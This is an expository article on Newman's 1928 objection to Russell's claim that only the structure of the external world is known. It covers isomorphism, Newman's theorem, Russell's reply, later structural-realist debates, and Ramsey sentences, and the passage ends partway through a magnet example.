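# Newman's Objection and Triviality Arguments against Purely Structural Correspondence

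## Structure, isomorphism and the claim that only structure is known

Newman's objection is an argument in the philosophy of science that a purely structural description of something conveys very little about it. The Cambridge mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised it against the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had argued a year earlier that physics gives us knowledge of the external world's structure and nothing else about it. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that unless Russell specified the relations that make up the structure, his claim amounted to little more than a count of objects. Philosophers have since raised arguments of the same form on subjects far from physics. These arguments all use a few ideas from logic, which can be explained with an example of four people, some of whom know one another.

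### Four acquaintances and four dots

In Newman's own example, a society has four members, A, B, C and D. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A. A and C have never met, and neither have B and D, so each member knows exactly two others.

A logician records this as a list of ordered pairs. Acquaintance runs both ways, so each of the four acquaintanceships gives two pairs, such as (A, B) and (B, A), and the full list has eight. That list is the relation *in extension*. Any set of ordered tuples (lists of objects in a fixed order, most often pairs) counts as a relation in this sense, whether or not the tuples have anything in common. This leaves out the relation's meaning. Russell's *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919) gives the example of "father", where all that matters to a mathematician is which couples consist of a father and his child.

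Relations with different meanings can share an extension. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, repeat a stock example from W. V. Quine: every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, but having a heart is not the same as having a kidney. (A property counts here as a one-place relation.) But an extension does rule out some meanings. Planarian flatworms have a pharynx and no heart, so the set of creatures with a heart cannot be the extension of "creature with a pharynx".

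A *structure* is a set of objects, called its domain, together with one or more relations on that set. The four people form a structure only when taken together with their eight pairs. Newman thought it meaningless to speak of the structure of a bare collection, such as a set of dots with no lines between them. The *cardinality* of a domain is the number of objects in it, finite or infinite, which is four in this example.

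Four dots on a circle, numbered 1 to 4 in order, can serve as a map of the society. The neighbouring dots are 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. If we pair A with 1, B with 2, C with 3 and D with 4, two people know each other exactly when their dots are neighbours. A one-to-one pairing of two domains is an *isomorphism* if each relation holds on one side exactly when its counterpart holds on the other. People say that two systems "have the same structure" when there is an isomorphism between them, and "structure" here means whatever all isomorphic systems share.

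Only eight of the 24 ways to pair the four people with the four dots are isomorphisms. If A is paired with 1, B with 3, C with 2 and D with 4, for example, then A and B, who know each other, land on opposite sides of the circle. If A and D had never met, there would be no isomorphism at all, because three acquainted pairs cannot be matched one-to-one with four neighbouring pairs. Someone who claims that the dots map who knows whom can therefore be wrong.

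There are eight isomorphisms rather than one because the society is symmetrical. An *automorphism* is an isomorphism from a structure to itself, and this structure has eight. Moving everybody one place round, A to B, B to C and so on, leaves the list of acquainted pairs unchanged, and so does exchanging A with C while B and D stay where they are. Someone who had only the dots could work out that every member knows two others, but not which dot stood for A, because for each of the other three places there is an automorphism that moves A there.

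None of this depended on what the people or the dots were like, or on the fact that acquaintance requires having met while being neighbours depends on position on paper. Newman said that to discuss the structure, one need only know where the relation holds. Frigg and Votsis give the example of three people ranked by height, three books ranked by price and three suitcases ranked by weight, which all have the same structure. The relations do share their logical form. Acquaintance in the little society is symmetric, since whoever knows someone is known in return, and it is not transitive, since A knows B and B knows C but A does not know C. Being neighbours on the circle is also symmetric and not transitive. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) stated the general rule that relations with the same structure have all their logical properties in common.

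The last definition uses the pairing that failed, which sent A, B, C and D to 1, 3, 2 and 4 and did not match acquaintance with being neighbours. Suppose someone carries the acquainted pairs across this pairing. The result links dot 1 with 3, 3 with 2, 2 with 4 and 4 with 1. Drawn as lines, these links form an hourglass made of both diagonals of the square and two of its sides. The hourglass is an example of a *pushed-forward relation*, which is the relation obtained on a second domain by carrying every tuple across a one-to-one pairing. Under the hourglass relation the failed pairing is an isomorphism, because the pairing produced the relation. No ordinary phrase describes what the linked dots have in common, but in extension the hourglass is as good a relation as being neighbours.

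"The dots have the same structure as the society" can mean two things. It can mean that a specified relation between the dots, being neighbours, matches acquaintance in the society, or only that some relation or other between the dots does. Any four dots satisfy the second claim, which is the basic idea behind Newman's theorem. William Demopoulos, whom Elkind and Shipley quote in *Why Russell Was Not an Epistemic Structural Realist* (2020), held that similarity of structure is a significant claim only when the relations are given independently of the mapping that makes them similar.

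### Russell's position in 1927

A puzzle about evidence led Russell to the idea of structure. People believe physics because they see what it predicts, such as an eclipse at the hour astronomers forecast. Yet physics describes the sun and the moon and contains nothing about anyone seeing them. The physical world looks so unlike the world of experience that it is hard to understand how experience could be evidence for it.

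Russell's solution starts from the causal theory of perception. A person directly experiences only *percepts*, such as a patch of colour, a noise or a smell. Percepts come at the end of causal chains that begin outside the body, and a person's beliefs about the earlier links are inferred. Russell did not think he could prove this, but argued for it as a scientific hypothesis, using cases such as a gun on a hilltop that goes off every day at noon. The further away the listeners stand, the longer the delay between seeing the shot and hearing it, regardless of how many other listeners stand in between. It is natural to conclude that something crosses the intervening space, including the stretches where there is nobody to hear it.

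Russell assumed that different percepts have different stimuli, a stimulus being the event just outside the sense organ. A listener who hears two notes at once can therefore infer two physically different stimuli. Since notes form a series from low to high, their stimuli must also form a series, ordered by some character that corresponds causally with pitch. The listener cannot tell what this character is like in itself. Similarly, a physicist may use the difference between blue and red, but not the blueness of blue. If one person saw red wherever another saw green, and green wherever the other saw red, nobody would ever discover it and no inference would go wrong. But if one of them saw a single colour where the other saw two, a simple test would reveal the difference.

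On this view, a perceiver is like someone who can see the four dots but has never met the members of the society they map. He knows what the dots look like and what it is for two of them to be neighbours. About the members, he can infer only that some relation among them has the same pattern. Russell concluded that the only legitimate attitude to the physical world seems to be "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties".

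The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) traces this conclusion to three principles: that people have direct access only to their percepts, that different effects have different causes, and that the relations between percepts have the same logical and mathematical structure as the relations between their causes. The conclusion depends mainly on the third principle. If different percepts always have different causes, percepts can be paired with causes, but the pairing alone guarantees only a pushed-forward relation, which is defined by carrying the relation between percepts over to their causes. It takes a further assumption to conclude that a relation already at work among the causes has the pattern found among the percepts, however plausible this may be for pitch.

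Russell admitted that even the pairing of percepts with their causes is rough. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he is frowning, and two glasses of water can look alike when only one of them gives the drinker typhoid. Different causes can thus produce indistinguishable percepts, and Russell called systems that match in this looser, many-to-one way "semi-similar". He inferred that physical theories always remain open to correction, but he did not think this made knowledge of structure impossible.

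Newman set out the attractions of Russell's view before attacking it. If the causes of experience lie beyond all experience, it is hard to explain how anyone could know anything about them. Russell could concede that their qualities are unknowable and still claim to know a great deal about their structure, much as a blind man can know the structure of a picture that others describe to him. The claim was precise, because "same structure" has an exact definition, and it gave meaning to questions that sceptics tended to dismiss, such as whether matter consists of atoms, which nobody can perceive. Newman compared matter to the London Underground, whose layout is easiest to grasp from a plan of each station and a map that shows every station as a single dot. To say that matter consists of atoms is to say that its structure can be divided in the same way, and whether it can is an empirical question.

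Russell had two further reasons to like the view. In *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* he had already used it against philosophers who say that the real world has counterparts to everything in experience but is quite unlike what appears. If there are such counterparts, he argued, they form a world with the same structure as the apparent one, and every proposition that people can communicate is true of both worlds or of neither. His other reason was that if physics gives only the structure of physical events, it gives no reason to think that they differ in kind from sensations. Russell could then count percepts as part of the physical world, as brain events whose quality is known.

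Not everyone agrees that Russell meant the doctrine strictly. Elkind and Shipley point out that in 1912 he listed relations of space and time among the things people know by acquaintance, and they argue that he never gave this up. The structure of the physical world would then be the structure of relations already familiar from experience. A 1927 passage counts against them, because in it Russell denied that the spatial relations people perceive are identical with those that physics assumes. They take him to mean that these are different instances of the same kind of relation. Their reading makes him consistent over several decades, but it is hard to reconcile with his repeated statements that only mathematical properties can be inferred. Newman attacked those statements, and the strict doctrine is worth examining whether or not Russell held it consistently.

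### Structure that outlives a theory

The idea returned for a different reason in 1989, when John Worrall introduced *structural realism* into the current debate. This is the view that science gives knowledge of the structure of the unobservable world but not of its intrinsic nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall wanted to do justice to two opposing arguments. The first is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The second is that the history of science is full of successful theories whose central objects do not exist, according to later theories. In the nineteenth century, for example, Augustin Fresnel treated light as a disturbance in an elastic solid ether, which James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory replaced with a field. Worrall held that form or structure survived the change, but content did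 not. If that pattern is general, a realist can believe in the structure of present theories without committing to the existence of the objects they describe.

Most philosophers now count more things as observable than Russell did. On Frigg and Votsis's account, a structural realist who starts from unaided observation holds that we have full knowledge of rabbits and thermometer readings but only structural knowledge of neutrinos. Russell counted rabbits as unobservable too, so he thought we had only structural knowledge of them.

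Structure also matters for transferring goals from one world model to another. A *world model* is an agent's representation of the possible states of its environment, how actions change them and what the agent observes in each. A *utility function* assigns each state of a world model a number that measures how good it is. When an agent adopts a new world model, its utility function is still defined on the states of the old one, and an obvious way to transfer it is to look for an isomorphism between the two models.

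How informative is the claim that two things correspond because they share a structure? The question arises for knowledge, where the two things are a theory and the unobserved world; for reference, where they are a theory's words and the objects those words are supposed to stand for; and for the transfer of goals, where they are an agent's old world model and its new one.

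## Newman's argument of 1928

### Any structure on any objects

The hourglass relates two dots whenever the members of the society paired with them are acquainted. It therefore gives the four dots the structure of the society, even though the pairing was badly chosen. More generally, by Newman's theorem, any domain of the right cardinality has relations that give it any specified structure, whatever its objects are.

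Newman thought this too obvious to need a proof. Votsis (2003) gives one in *Is Structure Not Enough?* and credits it to the philosopher Jeff Ketland. Let W be a structure with domain U and a two-place relation R, and let V be any set with as many members as U. Having equally many members means that there is a one-to-one pairing f between U and V, even if they are infinite. Now define the pushed-forward relation R′ on V by the rule that R′ holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when R holds between x and y. This definition makes f an isomorphism. If W has several relations, or relations with more than two places, we do the same for each.

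Votsis's version also covers the case where V has more members than U. Then f maps U onto only part of V, and that part gets the structure W.

The proof is short because any set of tuples counts as a relation in extension. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, note that every set therefore comes with every relation in extension on it. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 two-place relations on them. At least one of these has the pattern of the society.

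In fact there are three. To see why, take a structure W with n objects and ask in how many different ways one can impose it on n given objects. There are n! ways (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) to pair the two sets, and each pairing pushes a relation forward, but different pairings can produce the same relation. Pairings f and g do so exactly when going out along f and coming back along g leaves W unchanged, which means that the round trip is an automorphism of W. Each relation therefore comes from as many pairings as W has automorphisms. If |Aut(W)| is that number, the count of different relations is

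n! / |Aut(W)|.

For the society, this number is 24/8 = 3. The three relations on the dots are being neighbours, the hourglass, and the hourglass turned on its side, which links 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 4 with 3 and 3 with 1.

The more symmetrical a structure is, the fewer ways there are to impose it on a given set of objects. If all four people knew one another, every one of the 24 pairings would give the same relation. A ranking by height has no automorphism except the one that leaves everybody in place, so it can be imposed on four objects in 24 ways. Ten objects can form a circle in 181,440 ways and a ranking in 3,628,800. There is always at least one way, because no structure on n objects has more than n! automorphisms, and the argument against Russell depends only on this.

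### From structure to a number

Newman did not number his steps, but the argument goes like this:

1. We can know nothing about the unperceived world except its structure.
2. A collection has a structure only with respect to some relation R. If we know only structure, we know nothing about R except that it exists and has a certain pattern.
3. So all we know about the unperceived world is that there is some relation R with respect to which its objects have the structure W.
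4. By Newman's theorem, the same is true of any collection with the right number of objects.
5. So all we know about the unperceived world is how many objects it contains.

Even the number is something we could know only "theoretically", Newman added. (Later versions of the argument let a theory keep its vocabulary for observable things, and what remains then is more than a number, as Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, insists.)

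A philosopher could accept the conclusion without contradiction. It is damaging if one also believes that evidence settles questions about the world's structure, such as Newman's question about atoms. Demopoulos and Friedman think the whole objection rests on this belief. They argue that our knowledge of the world cannot be purely structural, because we discover the world's structure and do not stipulate it. They point out that much of the philosophy of science of the time gave up the belief and treated the theoretical part of physics as a matter of convention. The argument was a particular problem for Russell because he wanted to keep the belief.

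Newman's objection also weakened Russell's case against phenomenalism. *The Analysis of Matter* argues against this view, which Demopoulos and Friedman describe as the claim that statements about the physical world reduce to statements about perception. But if a statement about the physical world is true as a matter of logic once the number of objects is right, then, given that number, it follows from any statements at all, including statements about perception. Apart from claims about the number of objects, Russell's view therefore allowed the reduction that phenomenalists wanted.

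Russell might try to reject step 2, since he had a name for the relation that generates the structure of the world, "causal continuity". Newman imagined a map in which neighbouring parts stand for causally continuous events. He replied that if Russell held to his principles, "causally continuous" could only be short for "related in whatever way the map shows". If Russell knew anything more about causal continuity, he knew something non-structural about the external world, and step 1 was false.

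### Real relations

Russell defined a relation as the class of all tuples that satisfy some condition. Any list of tuples therefore counts as a relation, because being on the list is a condition. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, Russell would have to restrict what counts as a relation, and Newman considered two restrictions.

One way a defender of Russell might answer the objection is to say that physics describes only "real" relations, not "fictitious" ones, and that an arbitrary pattern may have no real relation to match it. Newman called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the objects it does hold between. For example, take four objects called a, α, β and γ, and the relation that holds between a and each of the other three but between no other pair. The condition "x is a, and y is α or β or γ" defines this relation, but only by listing the objects it holds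 between.

Newman conceded part of this. If we knew only that some objects existed, he did not think anyone could prove that real relations of every pattern hold among them. We could not even name the objects, since we could not explain which one we meant by "this" and which by "that". But Russell claimed to know at least one structure W, and anyone who knows W can draw a map of it with named dots. Each event can then take the name of its dot. If the four events are called a, α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between a and each of the others, and between no other pair. The phrase gives the relation a property besides its extension, so the relation is real in the sense defined.

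The same method works for the hourglass, which looked like a bare list of linked dots. If we label dots 1 and 2 with Latin letters and dots 3 and 4 with Greek ones, two dots are linked exactly when their letters come from different alphabets. Demopoulos and Friedman generalize the method. We take nameable things that stand in a real relation with the pattern we want, pair them with the events, and define two events as related when their partners are. This new relation between the events is as real, in Newman's sense, as the one between their partners.

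The reply has a gap that Newman did not mention. If W is symmetrical, knowing it does not settle which event is which. Someone who knows only that four events form a circle has eight equally good ways to match them with the dots, and cannot explain which event to call *a* without the pointing that Newman had just ruled out. His device avoids this problem only when W has no symmetries. The gap may not help Russell much, since a structure as intricate as the physical world's is unlikely to be as symmetrical as a circle of four.

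A more natural complaint is that people supply the alphabets, and events inside the sun do not become related because someone labels them with Greek letters. This seems right, but it relies on a different distinction, between relations that concern the events themselves and relations that depend on someone's names for them. Newman expected such repairs to continue indefinitely. He wrote that excluding unwanted kinds of relation "by describing them one by one seems bound to fail", and he thought the defender would have to call some relations important and the rest trivial.

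### Important relations

Russell had already used the word "important" in a similar way. A system of geometry can be true of points in physical space, but also of sets of real numbers if we treat each point as just its coordinates. Russell called the physical interpretation the important one.

Newman accepted this for geometry because we can distinguish the physical interpretation from the numerical one by checking which involves our percepts. But this test only helps us choose between sets of objects. As Demopoulos and Friedman stress, the problem with the claim that only structure is known arises after that choice. Even if we had a complete list of the events that make up the world, with no numbers or other extraneous objects on it, we would still have to choose between the relations that hold among those events. We would know only the structure of the candidate relations, which they all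 share, so we would have no basis for ranking their importance.

The defender could reply that importance needs no test, because some relations simply have it. Newman said that importance would then be one of the "prime unanalysable qualities of the constituents of the world", which he found absurd. He did not argue that it was absurd, and Rudolf Carnap proposed something very close to it in a book published the same year. But even if the reply is coherent, it does not rescue Russell's position. One relation can be important while another with the same pattern is not, so importance is not a logical property. Someone who knows that an important relation generates the structure W therefore knows more than mathematics can express, which the strict doctrine does not allow.

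Newman then asked what any classification of relations would have to do to help. He gave two conditions:

- (a) It must apply to relations between unperceived events.
- (b) If the relation that generates the structure of the world belongs to class C, it must be impossible to prove by logic that C also contains a relation generating any other structure one cares to name.

Dividing relations into real and fictitious meets (a) but fails (b), because of the alphabets. Russell's test for important interpretations fails (a) because it relies on involvement with percepts, which cannot sort relations that hold only among things nobody perceives.

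Even a classification that met both conditions would not be enough. Condition (b) concerns only what logic can prove, so class C might still happen to contain relations of every structure. Newman therefore wanted evidence that some structures are not set up by any relation in class C. Judging by collections of familiar things, he expected that every structure would be set up by some relation in the class.

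Newman's expectation is plausible for small collections but doubtful for large ones, such as the physical world. Among four people, there are only 11 possible patterns for a symmetrical relation such as acquaintance, if we ignore who is who. Four people who differ in age, street, profession and taste in music could well show all 11 under one everyday relation or another. With ten people there are 12,005,168 patterns, and it is much harder to believe that everyday relations cover them all. A defender of restricted relations therefore has a stronger case on this point than Newman allowed, but still has to find the evidence.

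### A relation known directly

Newman concluded that we can hold that we know more about the unperceived world than that it exists only if we directly grasp what it means for two unperceived events to be "causally adjoined", that is, to happen near each other in space and time, to overlap, or something similar. Russell's doctrine would then be that we can infer the structure of unperceived events with regard to one directly known relation, "causal proximity". That claim is informative, and it would be false if the events were arranged differently.

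It also removes much of what made Russell's view attractive. People first learn what proximity is from neighbouring percepts, and they would have to extend that concept to the inside of atoms. One can then doubt whether the theory even has a clear meaning. Phenomenalism does better here because it is only about percepts, and everyone knows what a percept is. And if we can know one non-structural fact about the unperceived world directly, an idealist may ask why we should not know others.

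Newman himself was unsure of the amended theory. Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, prints the letters that Newman and Russell exchanged that year. In one dated 29 May, Newman admitted that the meaning of causal proximity between unperceived events did not seem to him sufficiently assured. He was more inclined to start from succession. He believed he could grasp what it was for unperceived things to happen one after another, whereas he traced the idea of spatial distance to qualities of his own percepts. He did not know whether succession was enough to make a world.

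Eilan (2013), in *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception*, argues that Newman's objection threatens every causal theory of perception, not only Russell's. She holds that if such a theory is true, we must give up at least one of three claims: that mind-independent objects make our perceptual judgements true or false, that the concepts in those judgements refer to the intrinsic properties of the objects, and that experience gives us knowledge of those properties. To avoid this, she rejects the causal theory and treats experience itself as a relation to the objects. This is a more drastic step than Newman's, but it also aims to give the perceiver access to something besides structure.

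### Russell's letter

Russell replied on 24 April 1928, soon after the article came out. He wrote that Newman had made it "entirely obvious" that his own statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed this himself. He agreed that the only effective assertion in such statements was about cardinal number. He added that this would not be quite so trivial if the number was finite, as it might well be, but he did not want to press the point.

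He also explained, "I had not really intended to say what in fact I did say". He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space-time. A percept and an unperceived event could be "co-punctual", meaning roughly that they share a region, and one could pass in a finite number of steps between overlapping events from one end of the universe to the other. He regarded co-punctuality as a relation that might hold among percepts and that we can perceive. This had seemed so axiomatic to him that he failed to notice he had appeared to deny it. He had not yet worked out how far admitting it would protect him or weaken the rest of his metaphysics.

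This is very nearly Newman's remedy, except that it uses co-punctuality where Newman used causal proximity. Russell later printed the letter in his autobiography without explaining what it was about.

Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, disputes the usual view that Russell surrendered. He thinks Russell meant to write "not finite" in the bracketed remark. His reason concerns well-orderings, orders in which every non-empty part has a first member. Any two well-orderings of five events have the same structure, so the number of events settles the structure, but this doesn't hold for infinitely many events. For example, adding one member after all the others in the series 1, 2, 3, … gives the series a last member, which it lacked before, without changing its cardinality. Russell had assumed infinitely many events when he constructed points of space-time, so on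 Landini's reading he thought he had already escaped Newman's objection.

The evidence for the missing word is weak. Landini reports that the typed original shows no sign of it, although Russell corrected that copy by hand. The sentence also makes good sense without it, since a finite number of events would be a surprising fact about the universe. And if Russell reasoned as Landini supposes, he had misunderstood Newman. If there are infinitely many events, then for each order of that cardinality *some* relation puts them in that order, although their number does not determine which order they are in. So the claim that some relation well-orders the events with a last member is as trivial for an infinite collection as for a finite one.

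Landini makes a better point about the rest of the letter. He argues that Russell admitted only that we know of a correlation between percepts and the events that cause them, and that we could know this while knowing nothing about the nature of those events except their structure. But a correlation alone, like the pairing of percepts with causes in Russell's original argument, guarantees only a pushed-forward relation, which is defined on the causes by carrying over a relation among the percepts.

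By 1948 Russell had accepted Newman's point in print, though without naming him. In a passage of *Human Knowledge* that Grattan-Guinness quotes, he wrote that the relation which orders space-time must be defined in terms derived from experience. If it is, the statement that space-time has a certain geometry has substantial empirical content, "but if not, not". He suggested that the relation was contiguity or compresence, as we know them in sensation. Demopoulos and Friedman object that Russell's later theory of knowledge has the same ingredients as the earlier one, and that he never explained how it could now supply a relation that had been unavailable in 1927.

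### What is trivial and what is not

Newman's argument leaves some statements about structure with content. He wrote that the important ones concern the structure set up by "a given, definite, relation". In the society example, four people form six pairs, and each pair is either acquainted or not, so acquaintance can be distributed among them in 2⁶ = 64 ways. In exactly three of these, the four people form a circle. Claiming that acquaintance arranges them in a circle therefore excludes 61 of the 64 possibilities, whereas claiming only that some relation or other does so excludes none, because all three circular relations exist in extension however acquaintance is distributed.

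Here, a relation is given if one can specify it before looking for a match, and freely chosen if the only requirement is that it match. Some cases fall in between. Suppose someone may pick from a list of ten relations and, for simplicity, that each is equally likely to have any of the 64 distributions, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them forms a circle is about 38 per cent. With a list of fifty, it is about 91 per cent. Newman's demand for evidence amounts to asking how long the list is, because a claim of shared structure gradually loses content as the list grows and has none when the list contains every relation.

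To compare the structure of two systems, we must specify the relations on both sides. Suppose we compare a group of people with an equal number of dots. If we fix acquaintance as the relation among the people but can choose any relation among the dots, we can always find one that matches. The same is true if we fix the relation among the dots and choose freely among the people.

Votsis tries to defend structural realism without giving up its claim that structure is all we know. He grants that it would be uninformative to assert only that there is a relation with a certain structure. But he argues that the structural realist asserts more, because the structure comes from observation. Scientists discover how observable things are related, abstract the structure of those relations, and infer that the corresponding relations between unobservable things share it. In his view, it does not matter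 that one could have derived the same structure from set theory without any observation. Votsis compares someone who has one collection of 133 objects and another of 123. He can work out by arithmetic that the numbers add up to 256, but if he counts the objects he learns something about the physical world. Votsis says that the consequences of a mistake in counting would show that this is worth knowing.

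The possibility of a mistake shows why Votsis's defence fails. If someone miscounts and reports 255 objects, his report is false. Now suppose a scientist mistakenly arrives at structure W′ instead of W. If she asserts only that some relation in the unobservable world has structure W′, her assertion is still true, provided the number of objects is right. Observation explains why she named one structure rather than another, but her claim about the unobservable world could still be false only if the number of objects were wrong.

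What the claim tells us therefore depends on what "corresponding relations" means. We learn nothing if the corresponding relation is merely the pushed-forward one, but the claim is informative and might be false if we can specify the relation in some other way, such as the difference between stimuli that makes one note sound higher than another. But if we know that a relation makes notes sound higher, we know more about it than its structure. Votsis correctly says that Newman's objection was not aimed at Russell's assumptions about how percepts correspond to their causes. Those assumptions, however, supply all the content, and they do so only if they go beyond structure.

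Votsis's second defence is that nobody can pick out relations uniquely anyway. He imagines painting a line between every two people who are acquainted. "Acquainted" and "joined by a painted line" then hold of exactly the same pairs, so nobody can tell them apart by structure alone. Drawing on Quine, he argues that appealing to a background theory only moves the problem, because the terms of that theory need interpreting too, so realists must live with some unintended interpretations. He may be right, but the painted lines pose a milder problem than Newman's. Someone who cannot tell whether a report concerns acquaintance or paint still knows which pairs it covers, whereas someone told only that some relation has the structure of a circle does not. They would have been told the same thing even if nobody in the society had ever met.

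Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, traces the dispute to two readings of what Russell thought we know. On the first, we take a theory about the external world, replace every non-logical word with a variable, and assert that some values of the variables make the result true, which is a claim about cardinality. On the second, our knowledge singles out a structure up to isomorphism, so we know how the relations between objects are arranged but not which objects or relations they are. Lutz holds that this knowledge is far from trivial. On this reading, Newman's objection becomes a statement of the structural realist view that we know structure but not identity.

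In the society, the second reading fits someone who learns that acquaintance forms a circle but not who stands where, or even that the relation is acquaintance. He can still exclude 61 possibilities out of 64. Lutz is right that this is real knowledge, and the reading rescues a good deal of what Russell wanted. But the listener can exclude those possibilities because the report was about a given relation, acquaintance, whether or not he knew the word, and because someone who had met the members made it. There is no such informant for the unperceived world. Four objects alone have 65,536 two-place relations, and a structural realist who adopts Lutz's second reading needs some way to make his claim about a particular one of them, though he can describe them only by their patterns.

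## What remains when observation is held fixed: Ramsey sentences

A structural realist can try to single out an unobservable relation by its connection to things people can observe. For example, radium atoms are too small to see, but they make a Geiger counter click, and "whatever in this rock makes the counter click" seems to describe a particular property. Many structural realists have made this idea precise with the Ramsey sentence, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929.

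### How to build a Ramsey sentence

We start with a theory that has finitely many axioms, so that we can join them into a single sentence. Some of its predicates (the words for properties and relations) are observational, such as "clicks", and others are theoretical, such as "is a radium atom". We keep the observational predicates and replace each theoretical one with its own variable wherever it occurs. We then put "there are properties and relations such that" in front. The result is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*.

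Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, borrows an example from the philosopher Grover Maxwell. The theory is that if a radium atom decays, there will be a click in a suitably placed Geiger counter. Its Ramsey sentence is:

> There are properties X and Y such that, if anything has both X and Y, a suitably placed Geiger counter will click.

This requires so little that it is true even if no counter ever clicks, because X can be a property that nothing has. If we add to the theory that at least one radium atom decays, the new Ramsey sentence does require a click. It also requires something to have both X and Y, but that thing can be anything.

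Worrall and Elie Zahar nevertheless held that a theory's Ramsey sentence gives its structural content. In *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, Zahar (2004) argues that people can check directly whether an observational predicate applies to something, but they know electric charge only by description, through a theory that connects it with other theoretical properties and with observable events. They can therefore legitimately claim to know about charge only that something stands in those connections, which is what the Ramsey sentence expresses.

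Zahar adds that replacing a theory with its Ramsey sentence loses no testable content. If a theory implies a sentence that contains only observational words, the derivation cannot depend on which properties the theoretical words stand for. It works for any properties that fit the theory, so the Ramsey sentence implies that sentence too. Any observation that refutes the theory therefore also refutes its Ramsey sentence.

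The theory is still logically stronger than its Ramsey sentence. It adds the conditional "if the Ramsey sentence is true, so is the theory". Zahar proves that this conditional has no observational consequences of its own. Suppose it implied an observational sentence Z. By the same reasoning, Z would follow from the claim that the conditional holds of some properties. Logic alone guarantees that claim, because if the Ramsey sentence is true, some properties fit the theory, and if it is false, the conditional holds of any properties. So Z would be a truth of logic. Zahar concludes that no experiment could give us a reason to prefer the full theory, and that simplicity could not either, since the two have almost the same form.

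### Demopoulos and Friedman's argument

Structural realists want to claim less than other realists but more than anti-realists. The standard anti-realist position in this debate is *constructive empiricism*, which Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. Constructive empiricists who accept a theory believe only that it is *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including things that nobody ever observes, such as a pebble on the sea floor. They suspend judgement about whether its claims about unobservable things are true. If Ramsey sentences are to mark out a middle position, believing a theory's Ramsey sentence must involve believing more than that the theory is empirically adequate.

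Demopoulos and Friedman argued in 1985 that holding observation fixed hardly helps against Newman's objection. Suppose a theory is consistent, all its observational consequences are true, and the world has the right number of objects. Because the theory is consistent, it has a *model*, a structure in which it is true. As in Newman's theorem, we pair the model's objects with the world's and use the pairing to carry the model's theoretical relations over to the world. The resulting relations are values for the variables in the Ramsey sentence, and they make it true. Apart from the initial assumptions, the proof uses only set theory. Demopoulos and Friedman conclude that replacing a theory with its Ramsey sentence "trivializes physics", because all theories with the same observational consequences come out equally true.

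This argument has a small gap. Since the observational words keep their meaning, the pairing must also carry the model's observational relations to the actual ones. In *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), Ketland showed that such a pairing may not exist even if every observational consequence of the theory is true. In *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, Ketland takes the simplest known counterexample from the logician Johan van Benthem. It concerns the natural numbers, but we can describe it using an endless row of stones.

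The row has a first stone, and every stone has a next one. A theory describes this order correctly and adds that some stone is charged, that the first stone is not, and that the stone after an uncharged one is never charged. Since we can reach every stone from the first in finitely many steps, the last two claims rule out any charged stone. No set of stones therefore fits the description, and the Ramsey sentence is false. Yet the theory is consistent, and everything it implies about the order of the stones is true. This is possible because first-order logic, which generalizes about objects but not about sets of objects, cannot express that every stone can be reached from the first in finitely many steps. The theory therefore has models with extra stones beyond those we could reach, and in those models the extra stones are charged.

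Such cases arise only when there are infinitely many objects. They do not help the structural realist much, but they show that the argument needs a stricter definition of getting the observable facts right.

### Ketland's theorem

Ketland uses a language with two sorts of variable. One ranges only over observable objects, such as chairs, bar magnets and the pointers of voltmeters, and the other only over unobservable objects, among which he counts point particles, points of space-time and real numbers. The language has three classes of predicate. Observational predicates relate observable objects to one another, theoretical predicates relate unobservable objects to one another, and *mixed* predicates relate observable objects to unobservable ones, as "in" does in "there is an electron in this magnet".

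He replaces both the theoretical and the mixed predicates with variables that range over every relation in extension of the appropriate kind. The Ramsey sentence still quantifies over unobservable objects, in phrases such as "for every unobservable thing", but it has no words for their properties and relations.

A model of the theory is *empirically correct* if its observable part is isomorphic to the observable part of the world, with each observational predicate matched to the actual relation it stands for. Ketland proved that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with as many unobservable objects as the world has.

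Half of the proof is immediate. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations on the world's objects fit the theory. Together with those objects and the actual observational relations, they form a model of the theory. This model has the same observable part and the same unobservable objects as the world.

For the other half, suppose that the theory has an empirically correct model of the right size.

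1. Because the model is empirically correct, there is an isomorphism f from its observable objects to the world's, which carries every observational relation to the actual one.
2. Because the model is the right size, there is a one-to-one pairing g of its unobservable objects with the world's.
3. We push each theoretical relation forward along g. We push each mixed relation forward along both pairings at once, so that if it holds in the model between an observable x and an unobservable y, the new relation holds between f(x) and g(y).
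4. Together, f and g are now an isomorphism from the whole model to the world with these new relations on it. The theory is true in the model, so it is true of the world when its theoretical and mixed predicates stand for the new relations.
5. There are therefore relations of the kind that the Ramsey sentence requires, and it is true.

The isomorphism f must preserve relations that are given in advance, and it may not exist if the theory is wrong about observable things. The pairing g, however, can be any pairing. Ketland's proof thus applies Newman's theorem only to the unobservable part of the world.

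### A magnet

Suppose there are only two observable objects, a, which is magnetic, and b, which is not. The theory is that a thing is magnetic if and only if something charged is in it. When we replace "charged" and "in" with variables, we get the Ramsey sentence "there is a property C and a relation I such that a thing is magnetic if and only if something with C bears I to it".

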